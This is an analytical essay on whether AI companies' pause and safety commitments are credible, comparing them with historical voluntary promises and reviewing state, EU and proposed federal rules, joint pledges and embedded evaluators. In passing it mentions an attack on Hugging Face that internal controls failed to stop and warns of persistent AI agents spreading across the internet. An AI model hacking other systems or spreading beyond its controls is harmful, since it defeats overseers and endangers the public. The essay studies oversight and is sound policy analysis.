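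The hardest evidence to obtain is of a delay that hurts the company. The company would have to wait while a rival sold a stronger model, its own chips stood ready, and its share price fell, with a written rule as the only substantial reason for waiting. None of the six cases meets that description. Anthropic may come close in January if its security work is unfinished and a competitor has moved ahead, but it would then be following a standard it set for itself in November, which its scaling policy doesn't require.

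## How have similar promises fared in other fields?

Companies began promising to pause AI development only in 2023, and few of those promises have been fully tested. Promises in other fields have had longer to succeed or fail. In 1974 biologists agreed to put off some experiments, and they kept that promise, which was short and required little sacrifice. Chemical companies, firms with climate targets, nuclear powers and the owners of Ben & Jerry's had more mixed results. Their promises tended to weaken when keeping them came to require larger sacrifices, or when few people would notice a breach.

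### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In October 1989, the US chemical industry's main trade association launched a program called Responsible Care. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

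The codes required companies to have certain procedures but let them choose their own targets. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the duty to keep reducing waste by redesigning its production or by using less office paper. Companies graded themselves every year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. Scaling policies have much the same design, since AI companies also write their own thresholds and judge whether they have met them.

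King and Lenox could check the results because federal law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of those firms, 130 took part in the program in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

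Chemical firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program. In King and Lenox's main comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about concluding that membership slowed progress, but more confident that it had not sped it up. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). A member could therefore truthfully report large reductions that it would probably have made anyway.

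The program may have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, estimate that between 1988 and 2001 it reduced serious accidents at members' plants from 4.3 to 1.3 a year for every 100 plants. This estimate is uncertain, because members had more accidents than non-members, and the benefit appears only after a statistical correction for the kinds of firms that joined. But a better result on safety is plausible, because preventing accidents saves a company liability and insurance costs and mostly takes managers' attention, whereas reducing pollution often requires new equipment and may bring no profit. The studies of AI companies' voluntary commitments also found that companies did most where they had other reasons to act.

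From 2005, the association required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but the certification's design gave little reason to expect a large one. Auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions, according to an early draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). An auditor could similarly confirm that an AI company followed its own framework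 without requiring any particular level of safety.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which by one account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. There were also fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and they competed less with one another because the government regulated their business. Leading AI developers are also few, but they compete intensely.

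### Climate targets that disappeared

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracked 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The targets had run for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of those from the energy it bought. Of these companies, 633 (60.8%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) missed them. The other 320 (30.7%) stopped mentioning their targets without disclosing the outcome. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that Finnair's 2020 target, for example, was missing from the airline's financial statements when the year arrived, and that the company had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

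Some companies had good reasons to drop a target, such as replacing it with a more ambitious one. As a group, the companies whose targets disappeared cut emissions about as much as those that met theirs. But Jiang and colleagues found that 63.2% of the missing targets whose outcomes they could calculate would have failed. If that share held for all 320 missing targets, about 290 companies fell short in total, more than three times the official count of 88.

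The researchers found news coverage of only three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. If outsiders noticed breaches at that rate, a penalty of 8 in the earlier model of one company's choice would average less than 0.3 per breach. Missing a target had no significant effect on a company's share price, the tone of its press coverage or its environmental ratings, apart from one small exception in the ratings. But announcing a target had improved both press coverage and ratings.

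All three companies that did get coverage had admitted the failure in their own reports. Shares in two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, did about 6% and 4% worse than expected around the time the articles appeared. Two cases are too few to show that the articles caused this, but Jiang and colleagues worry that only honest companies may suffer. AI companies that publish their doubts about a model run a similar risk.

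Targets disappeared more often in countries that required companies to disclose environmental information (34%) than in those that did not (22%). The researchers suggest one explanation: companies under more pressure find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. If so, these companies behaved like the one in the earlier model that rewrites its promise to avoid the penalty for breaking it.

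The 61% success rate still counts in favor of voluntary promises, since no authority forced these companies to keep theirs. But it does not show how many of them would have cut their emissions without a target.

### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974–75

By 1974, biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. In a July 1974 letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumor viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. Other work with the technique could continue.

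Nobody could inspect laboratories or punish scientists who broke the recombinant DNA pause. Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That is hard to prove for every laboratory, but scientists earn credit by publishing, so they would have gained little from breaking the pause in secret. The eleven signers included Paul Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped develop the technique and were giving up experiments of their own.

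The pause was also easy to bear. It lasted about seven months, covered a small part of a young field, and delayed no product that was close to sale. The letter set no precise condition for ending the pause. It asked only for an attempt to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions", but it did call for an international conference to discuss them. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risks. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding.

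Anthropic's six-week training delay in November 2026 had a similarly vague end condition. The biologists let a large group of their peers judge whether it was safe to continue, but Anthropic will decide for itself.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They had no treaty and relied on each other's public statements. Apart from a few Soviet tests at the start, the three countries kept to the moratorium for almost three years, much longer than any AI company has paused.

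Large nuclear explosions in the atmosphere were detectable from far away, but a small underground test could pass for an earthquake. The Western powers therefore wanted inspectors on the ground, but the Soviet Union resisted because it feared spying, according to Bowdoin College (2023). The negotiators had not settled this dispute when the moratorium ended.

At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It conducted 31 tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States began testing underground within about two weeks and in the atmosphere the following April.

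The Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, so the moratorium did not fail because of a secret breach. Better monitoring would have helped the two sides reach a treaty, but it could not have made either of them want to continue the pause. US military planners had also pressed for new tests, and in a July 1961 Gallup poll, Americans supported testing by two to one. The size of the Soviet test series suggests that the country had prepared for it during the moratorium. An AI company that has paused its largest training run can prepare in the same way, by continuing smaller experiments and collecting chips.

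France had made no promise and tested its first bomb in February 1960, so the three powers could not have stopped all testing even if they had kept their promises. Under a typical competitor clause, France's progress might have released all three from those promises.

In August 1963 the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* lists 113 later signatories, though France and China stayed out. The treaty covered the explosions that other countries could detect most easily, but it left underground testing legal, which allowed the arms race to continue. People drafting an AI pledge face a similar choice about what to cover, because outsiders notice when a company releases a model but may not know that it is training one or using it internally.

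### Ben & Jerry's independent board

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the company's social mission. According to a court filing by Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026), the ice cream maker's charity, Unilever offered this arrangement to stand out from rival bidders. Independent directors would hold a majority. Another of the foundation's filings quotes a term that Unilever "shall not" remove one of them unless a majority of the independent directors request it in writing. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could also sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement.

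Unilever's contract with Ben & Jerry's was, on paper, much stronger than a scaling policy, because Unilever could not rewrite it alone. It held up reasonably well for two decades. The relationship began to break down in 2021, after Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end its sales in the occupied West Bank. Unilever then arranged to sell the local rights to an Israeli businessman, and the Ben & Jerry's board went to court to stop the sale, as Fortune (2022) reported. The two sides settled, but they were back in court in 2024 over claims that Unilever had censored the company's statements on Gaza. Unilever denied the claims.

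Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in 2025. By January 2026, six of Ben & Jerry's eight directors had left, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. New nine-year term limits, applied retroactively, forced out three of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum argued that directors had become ineligible and that it had acted within its contractual rights. It also accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing for defamation. Whatever the merits of the dispute, an owner that can change who is eligible to serve can get around a clause limiting its power to remove directors.

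In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, even over how directors are appointed and removed (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules, and claims over missed payments could proceed. Days later, the company named three new independent directors. Its co-founder Ben Cohen said it had added them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*).

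Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is in a stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's board in one respect, because it can elect most of the directors of the company that develops the models, while the Ben & Jerry's board oversaw a subsidiary whose owner controlled its money. But as with Ben & Jerry's, few people could enforce the trust's terms in court. Unilever accepted the board's independence for years before the board made a decision that was expensive for Unilever. The trust has not yet publicly forced Anthropic to give up anything of comparable value.

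### How AI compares

The table compares the cases on the features that seem to have mattered most.

| Promise | Could outsiders see a breach? | Number of actors | Cost of keeping it | Outside enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Yes, through federal emissions reports | 130 to 160 firms | Low for safety, high for pollution | None, then audits of procedures | No faster cuts in pollution, probably fewer accidents |
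| Climate targets | Sometimes, but few people looked | 1,041 firms | Varied | Very little | 61% met |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Usually, once researchers published | A small research field | Low | None during the pause | Kept until guidelines replaced it |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Yes in the air, often not underground | Three states | High | None | Lasted almost three years |
| Ben & Jerry's board | Yes | One owner and one board | Low until 2021 | Courts, on narrow grounds | Most directors gone by 2026 |

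AI most resembles nuclear testing in its small number of leading actors and in how much they can lose by waiting. A small group can negotiate more easily than a thousand companies, but each member also has more power to end the arrangement. As in 1961, a rival's progress can quickly convince a company that it would lose too much by pausing, and a company can prepare to resume during the pause.

AI is harder to monitor than chemical pollution. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's promises against legally required emissions reports, but most studies of AI companies' compliance have had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose. There is also no agreed unit for a model's danger, whereas carbon dioxide emissions can be measured in tons. A climate target can therefore pass one of the five tests for a binding pledge, having a trigger defined in advance, much more easily than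 an AI pledge can.

In other ways, AI companies should be easier to hold to their word. Governments can fine them, whereas no court could have ordered the Soviet Union to keep its moratorium. The public also watches AI companies more closely than it watched corporate climate targets. None of the 320 disappearances made the news, but Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment did, even though the company was open about it.

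These cases cannot show which feature matters most, because several features varied together. The recombinant DNA pause was short and narrow, and it required little sacrifice. Scientists led it, and no commercial product was at stake. Its success may have depended on all of these advantages or only one. The cases are also famous, so they may not be typical of promises in general.

AI commitments differ most from climate targets in how much harm a single failure can do. A company that misses a climate target adds a little to a global problem and can try again by the next deadline. But if an AI company releases a model that enables a catastrophe, nobody can undo the release, however well its competitors behaved. A 61% success rate is respectable for climate targets but would be alarming for promises to withhold such models.

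## Can law or joint pledges make the promises harder to undo?

A company can break a voluntary pledge with few consequences and rewrite it with even fewer. Law can add a penalty, and a joint pledge can reduce the competitive disadvantage of restraint by holding rivals to the same terms. California and New York have passed laws that make a company's own safety framework legally binding, and the European Union has a code of practice with a similar effect. But the two American laws let a company loosen its framework as long as it publishes the change.

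Joint pledges have made less progress. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading companies had publicly agreed that AI development should slow down, but the White House accord their companies signed that September contains no provision for slowing it.

### Frameworks with legal force

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests models against them, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using models internally. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

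New York nearly adopted a stricter law than California's. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to replace most of it with terms close to California's. The agreement removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours against California's usual 15 days, and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

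The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the code of practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model. This comes closer than any of the other texts to a pause commitment with legal backing, though the company still writes the criteria for acceptable risk. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only that chapter. Companies that don't sign must show the European Commission in some other way that they comply with the Act.

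| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| What the public sees | The framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk (the full texts go to the AI Office) |
| Must the company follow its own text? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed |
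| How it may amend the text | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Much the same | Send the new version and a change log to the AI Office within five business days |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

In the earlier model of one company's choice, the American laws raise P, the penalty for breaking a promise, but barely change R, what the company loses by rewriting it. Under SB 53, a company could loosen its framework, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment would have met this publication requirement, because the company published the new text and a long explanation at once. The EU has more power over a rewrite. A signatory that loosened its framework too far might no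 longer comply with the AI Act, so the Commission could object to the new text as well as to a breach of the old one.

The American fines are also tiny for companies of this size. At its offering price Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, and a $1 million fine is less than a millionth of that. European fines can reach 3% of revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. A lawsuit by an American state could still hurt a company more than the state's fine, by forcing it to hand over internal documents. SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers and violations, which makes it harder to hide a breach.

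Enforcement has hardly begun. The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, over GPT-5.3-Codex and over missing risk tiers, and neither complaint has led to a public decision. New York's law is not yet in force, and the Commission gained the power to fine model developers only four months ago.

### Liability for what a company says

Even a promise that no AI law covers can create liability if it misleads people. SB 53 likewise bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework. The rule does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

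Consumer law is broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, has long treated a company's privacy policy as a promise to its customers. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading courses. The company had promised not to share customers' personal data, then rewrote the policy and applied the new version to data it already had. It settled and agreed not to make such changes retroactively without customers' consent. By analogy, an AI company may change its promises for the future, but it could face an FTC case if it advertised a safeguard to sell a product and then quietly removed it. However, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it.

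A company's statements about its own conduct can count as advertising too. In 1998 an activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike over its public defense of working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the state's false-advertising law could apply to such statements, and Nike settled for $1.5 million before any court decided whether its statements were true. Public prosecutors can still bring these suits, but voters have since limited private ones to people who lost money or property, which excludes most people who might have relied on a pause pledge.

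Anthropic's public stockholders can now sue under securities law over a false statement that was important to investors, was made knowingly or recklessly, and caused their losses. Federal law protects many forecasts that come with proper warnings, but not statements made in an initial public offering. OpenAI faces fewer such duties for now. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

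Courts have treated companies' statements of ideals differently from their statements of fact. Investors in Hewlett-Packard sued after its chief executive broke the ethics code he had promoted, and in 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because it saw such a code as inherently aspirational. Investors in Massey Energy sued after an explosion killed 29 people at one of its coal mines in 2010. They challenged the company's statements about its safety record, which included specific accident rates. A judge let the case go ahead, and Massey's new owner settled it for $265 million.

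Securities law is also a weak way to enforce a pause pledge because investors must have lost money to bring a claim, and a company that breaks its pledge by releasing a profitable model may make them richer. They would have a claim only after something went wrong, and the law would then compensate them for a disaster that had mainly hurt other people.

### Do penalties make promises vaguer?

If courts punish companies over precise statements but excuse aspirational ones, a company's lawyers will prefer aspirational ones. This objection applies to any law that holds a company to its own text but lets the company choose the wording.

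Suppose a firm promise earns a company trust worth 4 and a vague one earns 2, and breaking the firm promise carries a penalty P. A company that sees a 30% chance of later wanting to break its promise prefers the firm version only if 4 − 0.3P is more than 2, so it chooses the vague one if the penalty is above about 6.7. A company that sees only a 5% chance will accept a penalty of up to 40. If the penalty is between those figures, only the second company makes the firm promise, so outsiders can infer from a firm promise that the company thinks it is unlikely to want to break it, as in Spence's model. The objection is therefore right that penalties reduce the number of firm promises, but the remaining ones become more credible.

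The record only partly supports the objection. Google DeepMind made its commitments conditional on what rivals do in February 2025, before any of these laws applied. xAI changed "would" to "may" that August, when the EU's rules had just begun to apply but California's SB 53 had not passed. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons for the change.

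Under these laws, a company can put what is legally required in one document and its more ambitious promises in another, which it can then describe as going beyond its legal duties. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept the RSP as its voluntary policy. OpenAI did something similar with its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. California's rule on misleading statements still covers both documents, but the duty to follow a framework clearly covers only the one the law requires.

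Lawmakers can make companies' promises less vague by specifying some of what they must cover. Rules in California and Europe led OpenAI to cover subjects it had dropped. A statute could also require a measurable trigger for each danger, or make a company wait before a looser rule takes effect. New York's original ban on unreasonably dangerous releases would have applied even to a company that had promised nothing.

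### A pledge that starts when enough rivals sign

Laws of this kind deal with one company at a time and do little about its fear of falling behind. A joint conditional pledge addresses that fear by having each company sign a promise that takes effect only once a stated number of rivals have signed too. This differs from a competitor clause, which releases a company from a promise already in force if a rival misbehaves.

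In the earlier two-company example, each company gains 6 if both hold back and 3 if both race, and a company that holds back alone gains nothing. The table shows one company's gain, assuming both race whenever no pledge is in force.

| The company's choice | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the conditional pledge | 6 | 3 |
| Refuses | 3 | 3 |

Signing never leaves the company worse off. If the rival refuses, the pledge stays inactive and the company races as it would have anyway.

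The hard part is choosing how many companies must sign before the pledge takes effect. If each of five leading companies has an independent 80% chance of signing, all five will sign only 33% of the time, at least four will 74% of the time, and at least three will 94% of the time. A low requirement makes the pledge likely to start but may leave out the most reckless company, while requiring all five gives each one a veto. Governments have made both choices. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and it has still not entered into force because several, including the United States and China, have never ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 countries that together produced at least 55% of industrialized countries' 1990 emissions, and it took effect in 2005 after Russia joined. An AI pledge could similarly set its requirement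 as a share of computing power rather than a number of companies.

Once the pledge is active, each company is again tempted to cheat. A company that secretly races while its rival holds back gains 8 instead of 6. If the rival catches it and starts racing too, the cheater gets 3. With a chance d of getting caught, cheating is worth 8 − 5d on average, so an honest company does better only if d is above 40%. Outsiders would notice a public release immediately, but they could easily miss a training run and would almost certainly not notice a company using a new model in its own research. The pledge therefore needs somebody inside each company who can check.

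### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies asked for help in creating such arrangements. In their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Among them were OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. The count on the statement's page reached 1,171, and the think tank IFP later put it above 1,300. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the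 tools without waiting for the government.

On September 12, Amodei took up the idea in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted more time between major advances so that companies could test each model properly, but he did not propose a halt. He warned that persistent AI agents might spread across the internet within six months. Amodei later summarized the plan as three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, joint work by industry and democratic governments to govern the pace, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

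Musk agreed within hours. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms (Wheatley, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In June, when Anthropic argued for the option of a pause, Scientific American quoted a prediction that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk's September post does not refute this, because endorsing a slowdown requires nothing of him until someone specifies who must stop doing what. Altman's promise on evaluators was the most specific part of the response, and OpenAI announced a pilot in November.

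### What the White House Accord requires

On September 29, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text is about a page long. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), and describes four layers of control:

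- **Internal controls** that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on the findings.

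The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text says that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time, but that the companies are committed to them regardless.

The Accord does not oblige a company to pause. It sets no capability threshold and no limit on training, and Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. A company that ignored it would face criticism but no penalty under the document itself. Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public would learn of a bad result only if the company published it or someone leaked it.

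Little in the Accord was new. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the Accord's practices, and that OpenAI's internal controls had not prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei called the Accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

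The Accord is easier to check than a pause pledge, because a company either has an outside auditor and an independent board committee or it doesn't. A company that publicly claimed to have both when it had neither might also be liable for a misleading statement. The Accord could add meaningfully to the commitments of Meta, xAI and Nvidia, whose own policies had promised less about outside evaluation than Anthropic's. But no signatory commits to giving up a lead, so the Accord does not test whether they would hold back together.

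### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's second essay, on November 30, outlined a law that would make the promises harder to undo. It would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, require government agencies or licensed testers to examine the model, and let the government block a release, training run or internal deployment that poses an unacceptable risk. His most specific proposal was a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a significantly more capable model, during which it could not use that model to improve the next generation. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

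The rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up the creation of its successor. During the 75-day wait, the company could still sell the new model, so it would lose less revenue than under a ban on release, but its researchers would keep using the previous one. The rule slows a company more when self-improvement is faster. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, 75 days with the old model accomplish what the new one would have done in 50, so the company loses 25 days. If the new model would triple the speed, the company loses 50 days.

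Lifland expects such a wait to delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimate, which Lifland stresses is very uncertain, assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

They disagree more about how to slow development further. One method Amodei described would cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. The other would block models that pass a capability threshold until safety and security catch up. Johnson reports that Amodei is more enthusiastic about blocking, because a company could end the delay by making its technology safer. Lifland prefers a cap, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle whether a powerful model is safe. Schelling described a similar choice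 between a precise but somewhat arbitrary rule and a sensible rule that people can argue about. Companies' past trouble with capability thresholds supports Lifland on this point. A cap would be easier to check, but it would not reward companies for better safeguards.

Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the gap as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. The theory of joint pledges also predicts this gap, because a company may accept a long wait that binds everyone but refuse one that binds only itself. A commitment to wait 14 days now, and 60 when its main rivals agree to 60, would show which explanation is right, but Anthropic has not made one. Its October roadmap set January 15, 2027 as the target for a policy framework on the pace of research, according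 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and the company must explain why if it decides not to publish it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could check whether a laboratory's researchers are using a model they are supposed to leave alone, which nobody outside the laboratory can see. They work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, so they can read internal discussions, question staff and check whether a control works as the company describes. Anthropic has let in METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and METR is also one of the four organizations in OpenAI's pilot. METR therefore already has a view into two of the main rivals, and a joint pledge would need an outside body with that kind of access.

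The embedded evaluators' independence is the weak point. The companies invited them and can usually end the arrangement. An evaluator that depends on access for its work or income may hesitate before announcing that its host has cheated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles this by stationing its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant and moving them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at all frontier companies, and Lifland agrees. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how the government could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

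### The bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would go beyond the state laws, but none had become law by December 4, 2026. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
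|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three proposals would remove a company's final say over its most dangerous models, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. Only the SAFE AI Act would give the government power over the pace of development, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Amodei's September warning covered only the next six months.

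Democrats, who won both houses in November, take control in January 2027, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had already called AI regulation a top priority. But Trump, who prefers self-policing, could veto any bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. A federal law could even weaken existing rules if it replaced state laws with milder ones. Amodei opposes that. He wrote, in passages Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that a company should not escape liability for harm simply by complying with it.

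### Capture, antitrust and China

According to Axios, Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic's call in June came days after it confidentially filed to go public, and Scientific American reported that skeptics saw the company's alarming announcements as business strategy. Mandatory testing also costs a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one.

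The charge fits some proposals better than others. A system of approvals could favor companies that know the regulator well. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mostly delay the leaders and give competitors time to catch up, so leaders would have little reason to seek one. The main duties in the American state laws do not apply to companies with revenues below $500 million. Capture seems more likely in the details of the rules, for instance if the companies write the standards for their own audits at the regular meetings the Accord calls for.

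Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle to a private pledge. US law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a good motive is a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, despite the engineers' argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. A court might see an agreement among AI companies to delay their next models as similar, though the companies would be trying to reduce harm to the public rather than prolong it.

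Antitrust law leaves companies some ways to coordinate. They may jointly lobby for a law that slows them all, and they can generally agree on safety standards that do not limit output more than necessary. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. The safest solution is for Congress to set the pace itself or exempt a defined agreement from antitrust law. Legal risk is a reason to involve the government early, but companies that have not asked for clearance can't fairly blame antitrust law for their failure to agree.

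A pledge among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can preserve it by restricting exports of advanced chips. That is plausible for a delay of about two months, Lifland's estimate for the waiting period. But the American lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary to make the risk very small. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

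Either plan would eventually need China's agreement and a way to verify compliance. The US and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for AI incidents, which lets them report an emergency but not inspect each other's laboratories. IFP recommends that they use their dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures before either side has decided to slow down.
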